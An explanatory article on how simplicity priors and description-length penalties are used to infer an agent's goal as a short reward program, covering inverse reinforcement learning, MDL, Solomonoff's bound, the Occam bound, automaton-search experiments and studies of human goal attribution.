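# Simplicity priors and description-length penalties in the search for reward programs

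## Reward programs and how their length is measured

A reward program is a short piece of computer code that scores behaviour. It takes a state of the world, or a recording of everything an agent did, and returns a number that is high if the behaviour meets some goal and low if it does not. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science use reward programs to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They record the agent, which may be a person, a robot or a piece of software, and then search possible programs for one whose goal would explain the recording.

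A search for reward programs usually finds too many that fit the agent's behavior. An agent that walks to a switch and presses it may want the switch on, want it on before noon, or want to stand where the switch is. Most methods choose among these candidates by favoring short programs. Some do so explicitly, by penalizing each bit of code (a description-length penalty) or by using a probability distribution, fixed before seeing the data, that gives short programs more weight (a simplicity prior). Others do so implicitly, by building programs piece by piece, which produces short ones first. Researchers disagree about how often this preference leads to the agent's actual goal, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure length and fit.

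### Working back from behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Ordinarily the designer supplies the reward function and the agent looks for a good policy. A reward function for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has an equally obvious formula for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take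 from earlier work on robot training.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has the behaviour and looks for the reward. Each recorded trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is a demonstration. Ng and Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and to teach machines skilled behaviour by example. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from the optimal control of a system. Economists have a parallel literature on inferring preferences from choices over time.

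An observer who knows an agent's reward can work out what it would do in places where nobody has watched it. A copied policy is enough to imitate the agent, but it offers little guidance once the environment changes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of infers the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Reward programs are far smaller, so a person can read the inferred goal in a line or two.

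To compare candidate rewards, the observer needs some account of how a reward leads to behaviour. Perfect rationality is the simplest account, and it fails on real recordings, because a single wrong turn gives the true reward a probability of zero. The usual repair is the noisy-rational agent, also called Boltzmann-rational, who mostly chooses good actions and sometimes chooses worse ones. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The model sets

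P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent. As *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the number β expresses how close to optimal the agent is: at β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1. With β = 1 the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 95 per cent. Small mistakes are common in this model and expensive ones are rare.

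Multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions gives a probability for the whole demonstration. Chance events in the world can be left out when comparing candidate rewards, because they contribute the same factor under each one. The surprise of the demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Behaviour with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, behaviour with a probability of one sixteenth carries 4, and certain behaviour carries none. Because probabilities multiply, surprises add up, both over the steps of one demonstration and over several independent demonstrations.

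Different fields interpret the noise differently. Economists usually assume that the agent chooses perfectly but responds to things the observer cannot see. The first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, treats the noise as the agent's errors. A third approach is to find the policy that matches the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. Rawat and Rust show that all three lead to nearly the same formula. In each, the observer assumes the planner, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, rather than learning it from the recordings.

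### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data would not determine an agent's reward. The crudest example is a constant reward, which makes every action optimal, so a perfectly rational agent with that reward might do anything, including what the observer saw. A noisy-rational agent with a constant reward would act at random, so assuming this kind of agent rules out the constant reward, but many other rewards still fit the data.

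Cao and colleagues describe exactly which ones. Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, along with the noise level λ (the inverse of β), the discount factor γ and the workings of the environment. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and set

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow. Whatever v one picked, an agent with reward f follows precisely the policy π. A count of unknowns explains why. With n states and k actions the reward contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free. In a world with ten states and four actions, thirty observed quantities have to settle forty unknown ones. Intuitively, the agent may step onto a tile because the tile itself pays, or because the tile leads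 to something that pays, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

Setting v to zero everywhere produces a reward equal to the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities, scaled by the noise level. This amounts to rewarding the agent for whatever it was already going to do, and it fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust use this example to show why the choice matters. Rewards that agree completely in the original environment can lead to different behaviour once actions have different consequences, and the main reason for seeking a reward was to predict behaviour in new conditions.

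Cao and colleagues prove that more varied evidence can identify a reward up to an added constant, if the observer sees the same reward at work in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Without such evidence, the observer needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards, those with few non-zero entries. So the field has had a preference for simplicity from the beginning, although it was not explicit in the early method.

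Goals written as rules have a second kind of ambiguity. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a task includes avoiding lava, but the demonstrations take place where there is no lava, nobody can learn that part of the task by watching. A program with the lava clause and a program without it are both consistent with the demonstrations.

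### Goals written as code

The rewards in the theorem above are tables, with one number for each state and action. A program can instead compute those numbers from a rule. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, collected 98 of them, and translated each by hand into a small formal language. The language has predicates for relations between objects, such as a ball being in a bin, and temporal terms such as "then" and "until". The resulting program takes a record of someone playing and computes a score.

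Other methods differ in how much of the program they leave to the search. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an engineer writes most of the program and leaves gaps for the numbers, and expert demonstrations guide the choice of values. In one task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The program for this task has five gaps, including the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it. If the reward exceeds the penalty, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives the search much more freedom. A large language model reads expert trajectories, writes reward functions in ordinary Python, and then revises them where they score states incorrectly.

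A program that reads the whole trajectory can also express goals that no reward for the current state can. If an agent is holding a key beside a switch that is on, the scene looks the same whether the agent took the key first or pressed the switch first, so a reward that depends only on the scene cannot separate the two histories. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward on current states can express. One remedy is the finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a related machine, the reward machine, directly from expert behaviour.

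Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" express roughly the same aim, but a person may find the second easier to plan with. This matters for any preference for short programs, because length is a property of the expression, so two programs that reward exactly the same behaviour can differ in length.

### Counting bits

A grammar, or domain-specific language, defines the set of possible programs. It consists of primitives, which the language does not define further, and rules for combining them. A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to each rule. Drawing rules at random according to these probabilities generates a program, and the program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules drawn.

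A very small grammar is enough to show how this works. An agent moves about a grid that contains a key, a switch and a coin. A goal takes one of three forms:

- an atom, with probability 1/2;
- both(g, h), with probability 1/4, which means that g and h both hold at the end;
- then(g, h), with probability 1/4, which means that g came about before h.

Here g and h are also goals, so the forms can nest to any depth. The four atoms are key held, switch on, on coin, and at right edge, and all are equally likely.

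A program's length can be measured by writing each choice in it as a string of binary digits. The code word 0 means that an atom follows, 10 means "both" and 11 means "then". The four atoms, in the order above, are written 00, 01, 10 and 11. The goal "switch on" becomes 001, which is three bits. The goal then(key held, switch on) becomes 11000001, which is eight bits, with two for "then" and three for each atom. The string needs no commas because no code word is the beginning of another code word of the same kind, so a reader going from left to right always knows where each one ends. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it in such a code.

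The code lengths match the grammar's probabilities, so a choice with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a choice with probability 1/4 takes 2. Grünwald's tutorial on description length presents this match as its most important observation. For any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code in which an item x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, the lengths L of any prefix code satisfy the Kraft inequality, meaning that the sum of 2^(−L) over all items is at most 1, so one can treat 2^(−L) as a probability. Choosing a code for programs therefore means choosing a prior over them, and each additional bit halves a program's prior probability.

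In the grid world, each of the four atoms has a prior probability of 1/8, so together they account for half of the total. Each of the 32 pairs of atoms has a prior probability of 1/256, which makes any atom 32 times as probable as any particular pair. Deeper nestings account for the rest, and the probabilities of the whole infinite collection sum to 1.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write goals as finite automata, so they encode the number of states, the accepting states and the transitions. Most of the length comes from the transitions, so the total length grows roughly as the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states.

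Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to measure length without depending on a hand-made code of this kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One sequence repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. Another comes from coin tosses, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. Compressible sequences are rare, since at most one in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by over 20 bits.

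Practical methods don't use Kolmogorov complexity directly, for two reasons. First, no algorithm can compute it for every object. Second, although changing the programming language alters it by at most a constant, that constant can outweigh everything else when descriptions are short, as descriptions of goals usually are. These methods instead measure length in a restricted language where it can be calculated, so their scores depend on the language.

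### Length plus surprise

Length alone cannot pick out a goal, since the shortest programs in a grammar are the same whatever the agent did. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, balances length against fit. Grünwald introduces it with the problem of drawing a curve through scattered points. A straight line may miss the pattern. With n points, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through every one of them and still predict new points terribly. A curve in between, with a few coefficients and small errors, usually does best. The two-part version of MDL turns that compromise into a rule: choose the hypothesis H that minimises

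L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, the natural value of L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H). When H is a reward program and D a set of demonstrations, that second term is the surprise.

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the same sum from Bayes's rule, which states that

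P(H | D) = P(D | H)·P(H) / P(D).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ P(H | D) = −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D).

The first term on the right is the surprise, and the second is the program's length if the prior probability of a program is 2^(−length). The last term is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The program with the smallest sum of surprise and length therefore has the highest posterior probability, and a program whose sum is one bit smaller than another's is twice as probable.

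This is an identity between two ways of scoring, and it gives no reason to believe that real agents draw their goals from such a prior. Grünwald says that preferring simple hypotheses is a strategy for inference, useful even where the world is not simple, and that it does not assume simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Anyone who reads the scores as actual probabilities of goals is adding that assumption.

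Working systems often add an adjustable penalty weight, which sets how much length counts against fit. A weight of w on the length corresponds to a prior of 2^(−w·length), so with a larger weight, a longer program needs more evidence to be preferred. The weight may differ from 1 unintentionally. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues minimise size + θ·surprise with θ set to 1, but they measure size in bits and surprise in natural-log units (nats), each about 1.44 bits. Each bit of program length therefore adds as much to their score as about 1.44 bits of surprise.

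### The key and the switch

Suppose the agent in the grid world makes a detour to pick up the key, then goes to the switch and presses it. We can compare three programs: "switch on", both(key held, switch on), and then(key held, switch on). We call them "switch", "both" and "then" for short.

An agent that wanted only the switch on would have little reason to make the detour. If it behaved this way one time in sixteen, the behavior would carry 4 bits of surprise. An agent that wanted both the key and the switch on could do the two in either order. If both orders were equally convenient, it would choose this one half the time, which is 1 bit. An agent that wanted the key before the switch would do what the observer saw, with a surprise of about 0 bits. The value is not exactly 0 because a noisy agent is never perfectly predictable.

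| Program | Length | Surprise per demonstration | Total after one | Total after two | Posterior after one | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 57% | 9% |
| both(key, switch) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 14% | 18% |
| then(key, switch) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 29% | 73% |

A program's length is counted once, but its surprise is added with every demonstration, so after n demonstrations the totals are 3 + 4n bits for "switch", 8 + n for "both" and 8 for "then". "Then" is five bits longer than "switch" but saves four bits each time the agent takes the key first. After one demonstration, "switch" has the lowest total and the detour is treated as noise. After two, "then" has the lowest total, two bits below "both". "Both" never has the lowest total because it is as long as "then" and leaves the order of events to chance.

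The posteriors follow from the totals. After one demonstration the weights 2^(−7), 2^(−9) and 2^(−8) are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, and after two the ratio is 1 : 2 : 8. With a single demonstration "switch" is the most probable goal, but the two goals that involve the key have a combined probability of 43 per cent. An observer who considered only "switch" would be far too confident that the agent has no interest in keys. Vitányi and Li make the same point with a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. If the first value is twice as likely to be correct, it is the best single hypothesis, but the best forecast for heads is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 4/9.

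These percentages compare only three spellings. The grammar also contains both(switch, key), which has the same meaning, length and surprise as both(key, switch). Counting it would raise that meaning's share after two demonstrations from 18 to 31 per cent, though "then" would still lead with 62 per cent. A search for the single lowest total implicitly chooses to score each goal by its best spelling rather than add up all its spellings.

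*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models how people infer desires from actions. The model combines a grammar of And, Or and Then with a prior that penalises length and a noisy-rational agent. In the experiment, 33 participants saw 19 pictures of an agent's route among three locations and rated how strongly they believed in each of the three desires the model ranked highest. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92. A variant with the same prior but no noise, in which a desire either permits the route or forbids it, reached 0.80. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the full model's advantage is reliable but may be small. Because participants rated only those three desires, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought of others.

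One picture closely resembles the case of the key and the switch. The agent visits A and then C, and participants favoured "A then C" over "A and C". The variant without noise cannot explain this preference, since both desires permit the route and the two expressions are equally long. In the full model, "A and C" becomes less likely because an agent with that desire could just as well have gone to C first. When participants saw the agent take the same route on two days, they became more confident that the order mattered.

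## The view that the shortest adequate reward program is the best guess

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the sum of length and surprise to judge how probable a task is, not just to break ties. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and assume that a task's probability falls exponentially as the sum rises. The program with the lowest sum is then the most probable account of what the agent was trying to do. Loosely, a program is adequate if it makes the demonstrations unsurprising, and the shortest adequate program is the best guess. The argument for this view starts with theorems about prediction that are much older than reward programs.

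### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, described a way to predict any sequence of binary digits. On a fixed universal machine, each program whose output begins with the digits seen so far gets the weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. The predicted probability of a 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print a 1 next. The method averages over all these programs instead of choosing one, and the short programs dominate the average.

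Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the errors of this predictor add up to a finite total. Suppose the digits come from a random source, and the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities has K bits. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the source's own probability, and square it. As Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the theorem, the expected sum of these squares is less than about

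(K ln 2) / 2,

however long the sequence runs. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is about 35. Spread over 10,000 digits, that is an average squared error of 0.0035, or a typical gap of 6 percentage points between the predicted probability and the true one. Over a million digits the typical gap is 0.6 points.

The proof uses the fact that the true source is one of the programs in the average, with a weight of about 2^(−K). The average therefore assigns any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability the source assigns it, so the predictor's total surprisal exceeds the source's by at most K bits. Errors in the probabilities add to this excess on average, so large errors cannot continue forever.

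For a source without randomness, *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the total amount by which the predictor's probabilities for the correct digits fall short of 1. This total is at most K ln 2. With K = 20 it is below 14, so the predictor can give the correct digit a probability below 1/2 at most 27 times in an endless sequence.

Solomonoff's third kind of induction learns from pairs of questions and answers, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each new question. It fits an agent responding to situations, with the situation as the question and the action as the answer. The predictor's total expected squared error stays below k ln 2, where k is the length of the shortest description of whatever produces the answers. An agent that feeds a short reward program into a compact planner has a short description, so an observer using this method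 will soon predict its actions well.

This guarantee concerns actions and does not single out a reward, because k measures reward and planner together and the average includes programs that describe the behaviour without any goal. The theorem also does not guarantee that errors will stay low when the setting changes. Solomonoff imagines asking the system many questions about algebra, until its errors are small, and then switching to linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only the first, so k is larger and the bound allows more errors. Similarly, an observer who has watched an agent in one building may make new errors when the agent moves to another.

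The bound is also uninformative when there are few demonstrations. Two demonstrations of 15 steps contain 30 choices. If each choice is between two actions, the total squared error cannot exceed 30, which is already below the bound of 35 for a 100-bit source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key justification for this kind of prediction on long sequences of low complexity, but demonstrations are usually short. The predictor is also incomputable, and according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), so is any other predictor that satisfies the theorem. Practical methods instead pick a single short program from a limited grammar, so they need a different guarantee.

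### The Occam bound

Some reward programs simply accept or reject a trajectory. Someone draws m trajectories independently from some distribution, labels each one by whether it meets the true goal, and finds a program of this kind that agrees with all m labels. How often will that program be wrong about new trajectories from the same distribution?

A program that errs on a fraction ε of trajectories will match all m labels with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a single program chosen beforehand, this settles the matter. A search, however, tries a great many programs, and if it tries enough of them a bad one will fit by luck. The remedy is to demand more of longer programs. Call a program of L bits bad if its error rate is so high that it has a chance of at most d·2^(−L) of matching every label. By the Kraft inequality the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, so the chance that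 any bad program at all gets through is at most d. Setting e^(−εm) equal to d·2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every program that fits all the labels has an error rate of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

The goal `then(key held, switch on)` takes 8 bits in the small grammar of the grid world. If it fits 50 labelled trajectories, then with 95 per cent confidence (d = 0.05) it errs on at most 17 per cent of new ones. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent takes 171 labelled trajectories. With only two, the bound is 4.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

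*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the bound for a learner that always returns the shortest program that fits. If the true rule is in the language, it fits too, so the learner's program is never longer than the true rule. The bound therefore holds with the true rule's length in the formula, even though nobody knows the true rule.

A short program that fits the labels deserves trust because there are few short programs. At most 2^L programs have L bits or fewer, so when L is small, it is unlikely that any of them would match fifty labels by accident. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents a closely related theorem as coming surprisingly close to "a mathematical justification for why the Razor works", at least where Occam's razor concerns description length. The theorem doesn't support other readings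 of the razor, such as a preference for theories that posit fewer kinds of thing.

The scarcity of short programs doesn't depend on what they mean, so the proof holds for any code chosen before the labels are seen. If a code gave its shortest word to an elaborate goal about the phases of the moon, that goal would get the tightest guarantee. Ranking goals by ordinary notions of simplicity therefore needs a separate argument, for instance that such a ranking is more likely to give the true goal a short code word.

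Yang and colleagues also point out that a language able to express a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits. Those bits matter little with plenty of data. They raise the bound by 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 labels, but by 28 with 50 labels. When noise causes programs to miss some of the labels, *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives a weaker bound, in which the true error rate is at most the observed one plus the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m. For the 8-bit goal, the square-root term is 29 percentage points with 50 labels, and reducing it to 5 takes 1,709 labels.

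Demonstrations do not fit this theorem well. They mostly show the agent succeeding, and nobody has labelled the paths it would have regarded as failures. The steps within one recording also depend on each other. The guarantee covers only trajectories from the distribution that supplied the labels, so two programs with the same length, the same fit to the labels and the same guarantee can still disagree widely on trajectories outside that distribution.

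Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with language models that solve a problem by splitting it into subproblems. One model reads its entire working so far, and the other reads only the current subproblem. With enough data, the first model catches up with the second on problems like those in training, but its accuracy collapses on problems only modestly longer, while the second model's holds up. The first model can represent the correct rule, but it can also represent shorter rules that happen to work throughout training, such as copying an intermediate value that always equals the final answer. A preference for short rules then selects one of these over the correct rule.

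### What fit achieves without a length penalty

The fullest implementation of the view built on two earlier methods that ignored program length. These methods are a useful baseline because they show how far the demonstrations alone can narrow the choice of reward program.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot has already been told to reach a recharge tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations are meant to teach it that after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A small grammar of formulas about the past ("historically", "once", "since") generates 930 candidate rules. All start out equally probable, except that a rule is excluded if the demonstrator obeys it less often than an agent moving at random would. A rule's score depends on how much more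 often the demonstrator obeys it than the random agent does. The search found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. It computed the random agent's success rate for only 172 of the candidates, because when one rule implies another and the demonstrations satisfy both equally often, the stricter rule scores at least as well.

So fit by itself pulls towards demanding goals, which tend to be long ones. A penalty on length pulls the other way.

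*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces this score with a better model of the agent and compares eight candidate tasks on six demonstrations. In one demonstration, the agent failed because it kept slipping and ran out of time. The true task was to recharge, avoid lava, and not recharge while wet. The scores are natural log-likelihoods relative to an agent that moves at random.

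| Candidate task | Score |
|---|---|
| No task (random movement) | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores highest although it is the longest on the list. It leads the runner-up by 12 units, or about 17 bits, so under a standard two-part code it would still rank first as long as the "avoid lava" clause took fewer than 17 bits to write. Two of the three true clauses score worse than random movement when tested alone, and "avoid lava" adds 12 to the score only once the other two are in place. A search that tested clauses one at a time and discarded the poor ones would therefore never find the true task.

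The length penalty made no difference with six demonstrations and eight candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia nevertheless regard a good prior as essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from only one or two demonstrations. They leave open how to set it, and warn that a prior can outweigh structure in the likelihood that would have helped the search.

### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

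The 2021 method addresses the harder problem, with one or two demonstrations and an infinite set of candidates. The candidates are all the finite automata that read tile colours. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call an automaton's score its energy. This is again size + θ·surprise, and the automaton's probability is proportional to e^(−energy).

The encoding of automata adds no length for transitions that leave the state unchanged. A task that ignores most colours therefore has a short description, while a task that depends on remembering something, such as whether the agent is still wet, has a longer one because it must include transitions into and out of an extra state.

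Setting θ to 1 mixes bits with natural-log units, which gives length extra weight. In the key-and-switch example, two demonstrations gave the goal "key, then switch" a probability of 73 per cent when everything was in bits. With the same lengths and behaviour, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' formula gives it 55 per cent and raises the shorter goal, "switch", from 9 to 32 per cent. Setting θ to about 1.44 would restore the standard two-part code. L*LM (2024), a later system that uses the same search as a component, puts the weight on size instead and sets it according to how large an automaton one expects, which makes the prior belief behind the weight explicit.

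To compute surprise, the method needs a planner. A completed path is worth λ if the automaton accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Working backwards from the end, the planner gives each chance event the average value of its outcomes. Where the agent has a choice among actions with values Q, the planner gives the situation the value

V = ln Σ exp(Q),

and the agent takes an action with probability exp(Q − V). This is the noisy-rational agent again, applied to whole histories, with λ in the role of β. Of all the policies that complete the task equally often, it is the one that assumes least about how the agent goes about it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed λ at 10 and got nearly identical results when they chose it so that the agent would succeed about four times in five.

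Averaging over chance events can change how the candidate tasks rank. An older planner instead let the agent's choices depend on luck that hadn't happened yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared it with the newer planner, using the same candidates and a single recording in which the agent tries and fails to reach the recharge tile. With the newer planner, the true task came out more than three times as likely as each of its rivals, while with the older one it came last, below random movement.

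The remaining problem is where to look. A small change to an automaton can alter its verdict on thousands of paths at once, so there is no slope leading from one automaton to a better one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a slope in a different place. They arrange the demonstrations as a tree and ask, at each point, how much the agent could have gained by leaving the recorded path there. These "pivot values" are all one needs to compute the probability of the demonstrations, and surprise is a smooth function of them. One can therefore calculate how the surprise would change if leaving the path at a given point k were worth slightly more. Each recorded action, leading from point i to point j, contributes

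p(i, k) − p(j, k),

where p(x, k) is the probability that an agent at x would follow the recording as far as k and leave it there. The derivative is the sum of these contributions. It agrees with common sense: the demonstrations become less surprising if the options the agent passed up were worth less, or if the options its actions kept open were worth more.

In the running example, the agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid where, with probability 1/32, wind pushes it down whatever it does. It slips into the water, detours to a drying tile, and then heads for a recharge tile. Suppose the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge". The detour is odd under that guess because a direct route to the recharge tile was open, and the derivative is largest where the agent turned away from that route. The demonstrations lack labelled examples, so the search creates them step by step. It samples a path that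 departs from the demonstration at that turn and that the current automaton accepts, such as the direct route, and relabels it a failure. Where the derivative is negative, the search picks a path that the automaton rejects and relabels it a success.

The search passes these labels to an existing program that finds automata by solving logical constraints. The program lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with every label, and the search draws one of them with probability proportional to e^(−size). Length therefore affects both which candidate the search proposes and how it scores that candidate.

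The rest of the search uses simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a dead end. The search always accepts a candidate with lower energy, and it accepts one whose energy is higher by D with probability e^(−D/T). The temperature T starts at about 100 and falls by 1 with each iteration. At the fifteenth iteration T is still 86, and a candidate whose energy is higher by 10 has an 89 per cent chance of acceptance. Every ten iterations the search also returns to one of its earlier sets of labels, strongly favouring sets that led to low energy. Early in a run, energy therefore guides the search mainly through these returns.

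### Two experiments on one grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on the grid just described. The true task was to recharge, avoid lava and, after touching water, dry off before recharging. In the first experiment, the search received two complete demonstrations and could return any automaton over the four colours. In one demonstration the agent went straight to a recharge tile, and in the other it slipped into the water and dried off first. In the second experiment, the search received only the unfinished recording of the wet agent and was limited to automata that already required recharging and avoiding lava. The recordings were not labelled as successes or failures in either experiment.

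They compared the method with two simpler searches. One listed automata from smallest to largest and could skip those that rejected the demonstrations. The other was the same method, except that it chose at random where to leave the recorded path. It still used the sign of the derivative to decide which label to flip.

In both experiments, the full method reached low energies in far fewer iterations than the alternatives and found more of the highly probable automata. With the unfinished recording, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. With the two complete demonstrations, the energy fell sharply at iteration 15, when the search found the rule that the agent cannot complete the task after touching lava. This rule is hard to find by going through automata in order of size, because many small automata lack it and the search had to generate a number of example failures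 to rule them out.

In the first experiment, the method took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the size-ordered list and 764 for the random version. In the second, it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for the list and 464 for the random version. Most of this time went into computing a planner for each new automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to count iterations, because their method often returns to an automaton it has already tried and so has fewer planners to compute.

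The search through automata in order of size is the purest form of the preference for short programs. It examined many more distinct automata than the full method but found worse ones. The good candidates were evidently some way down the size-ordered list, and they came near the top only after the surprise calculation supplied labels that ruled out the smaller automata.

In both experiments the best automaton contained the rule about drying off. It differed from the true one mainly in how it classified what the agent does after visiting one particular colour of tile. On this grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, the agent's route effectively ends at the leftmost tile of that colour, so automata that differ on later events predict the same behaviour, and many of them had exactly the same energy. Only a different grid would separate them, however long the search ran, and the same holds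 for rules that the demonstrations never trigger.

This is an impressive demonstration of searching, but weaker evidence that the lowest energy belongs to the true goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used one grid and one task, and they checked the learned automata by comparing them with the true one, not by trying them in a new environment. They kept θ at 1 throughout, so they had no run without the length term to show what that term contributed. Some of the simplicity also came from preprocessing. Before searching for automata, they deleted blank tiles from the labelled paths and merged repeated colours into one, which favours automata that do not count. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) repeats the experiments but encodes automata as combinations of smaller ones, which changes the measure of size.

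### How people attribute goals

People infer each other's goals from a few seconds of behaviour and seem to be good at it. If they do so by weighing the length of a reward program against how surprising the behaviour would be under it, that is a reason to build machines that do the same. An experiment by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues bears on whether they do. The full model's correlation with participants' ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a variant that used a simple consistency test.

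Squaring the correlations shows that the full model accounts for 85 per cent of the variation and the variant for 64 per cent. The two share a prior, so the 21-point difference is due entirely to the likelihood. Only the full model considers how likely an agent with a given desire would be to take this route rather than another that satisfies it, given the effort each requires. The variant's 64 per cent is not due to the length prior alone, because the consistency test also eliminates desires that the route contradicts.

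*Compositional desires as compositional programs* (Velez-Ginorio, 2021) re-analyses this experiment and adds two more. It also gives the prior an explicit form, in which a desire's probability falls exponentially with the number of grammar rules needed to build it. A single object takes 1 rule, a choice or sequence of two takes 3, and a combination of three takes 5.

| What participants saw | Participants | Pictures | Full model | Same prior, weaker likelihood |
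|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete routes | 33 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unfinished routes to desired objects | 30 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Unfinished routes between factory machines | 30 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

For the unfinished routes, a consistency test alone would not make sense, because the agent has not yet satisfied its desire. Velez-Ginorio therefore gave the rival model a different likelihood, which excludes a desire if the agent has already done something incompatible with it and otherwise assumes that the agent hardly cares how far it walks. In one example, the agent visits B and then takes a few steps that make sense if it is heading to C but not if it is heading to A. Participants and the full model both rated "B then A" as unlikely. The rival model rated it much higher because it does not count wasted steps as evidence.

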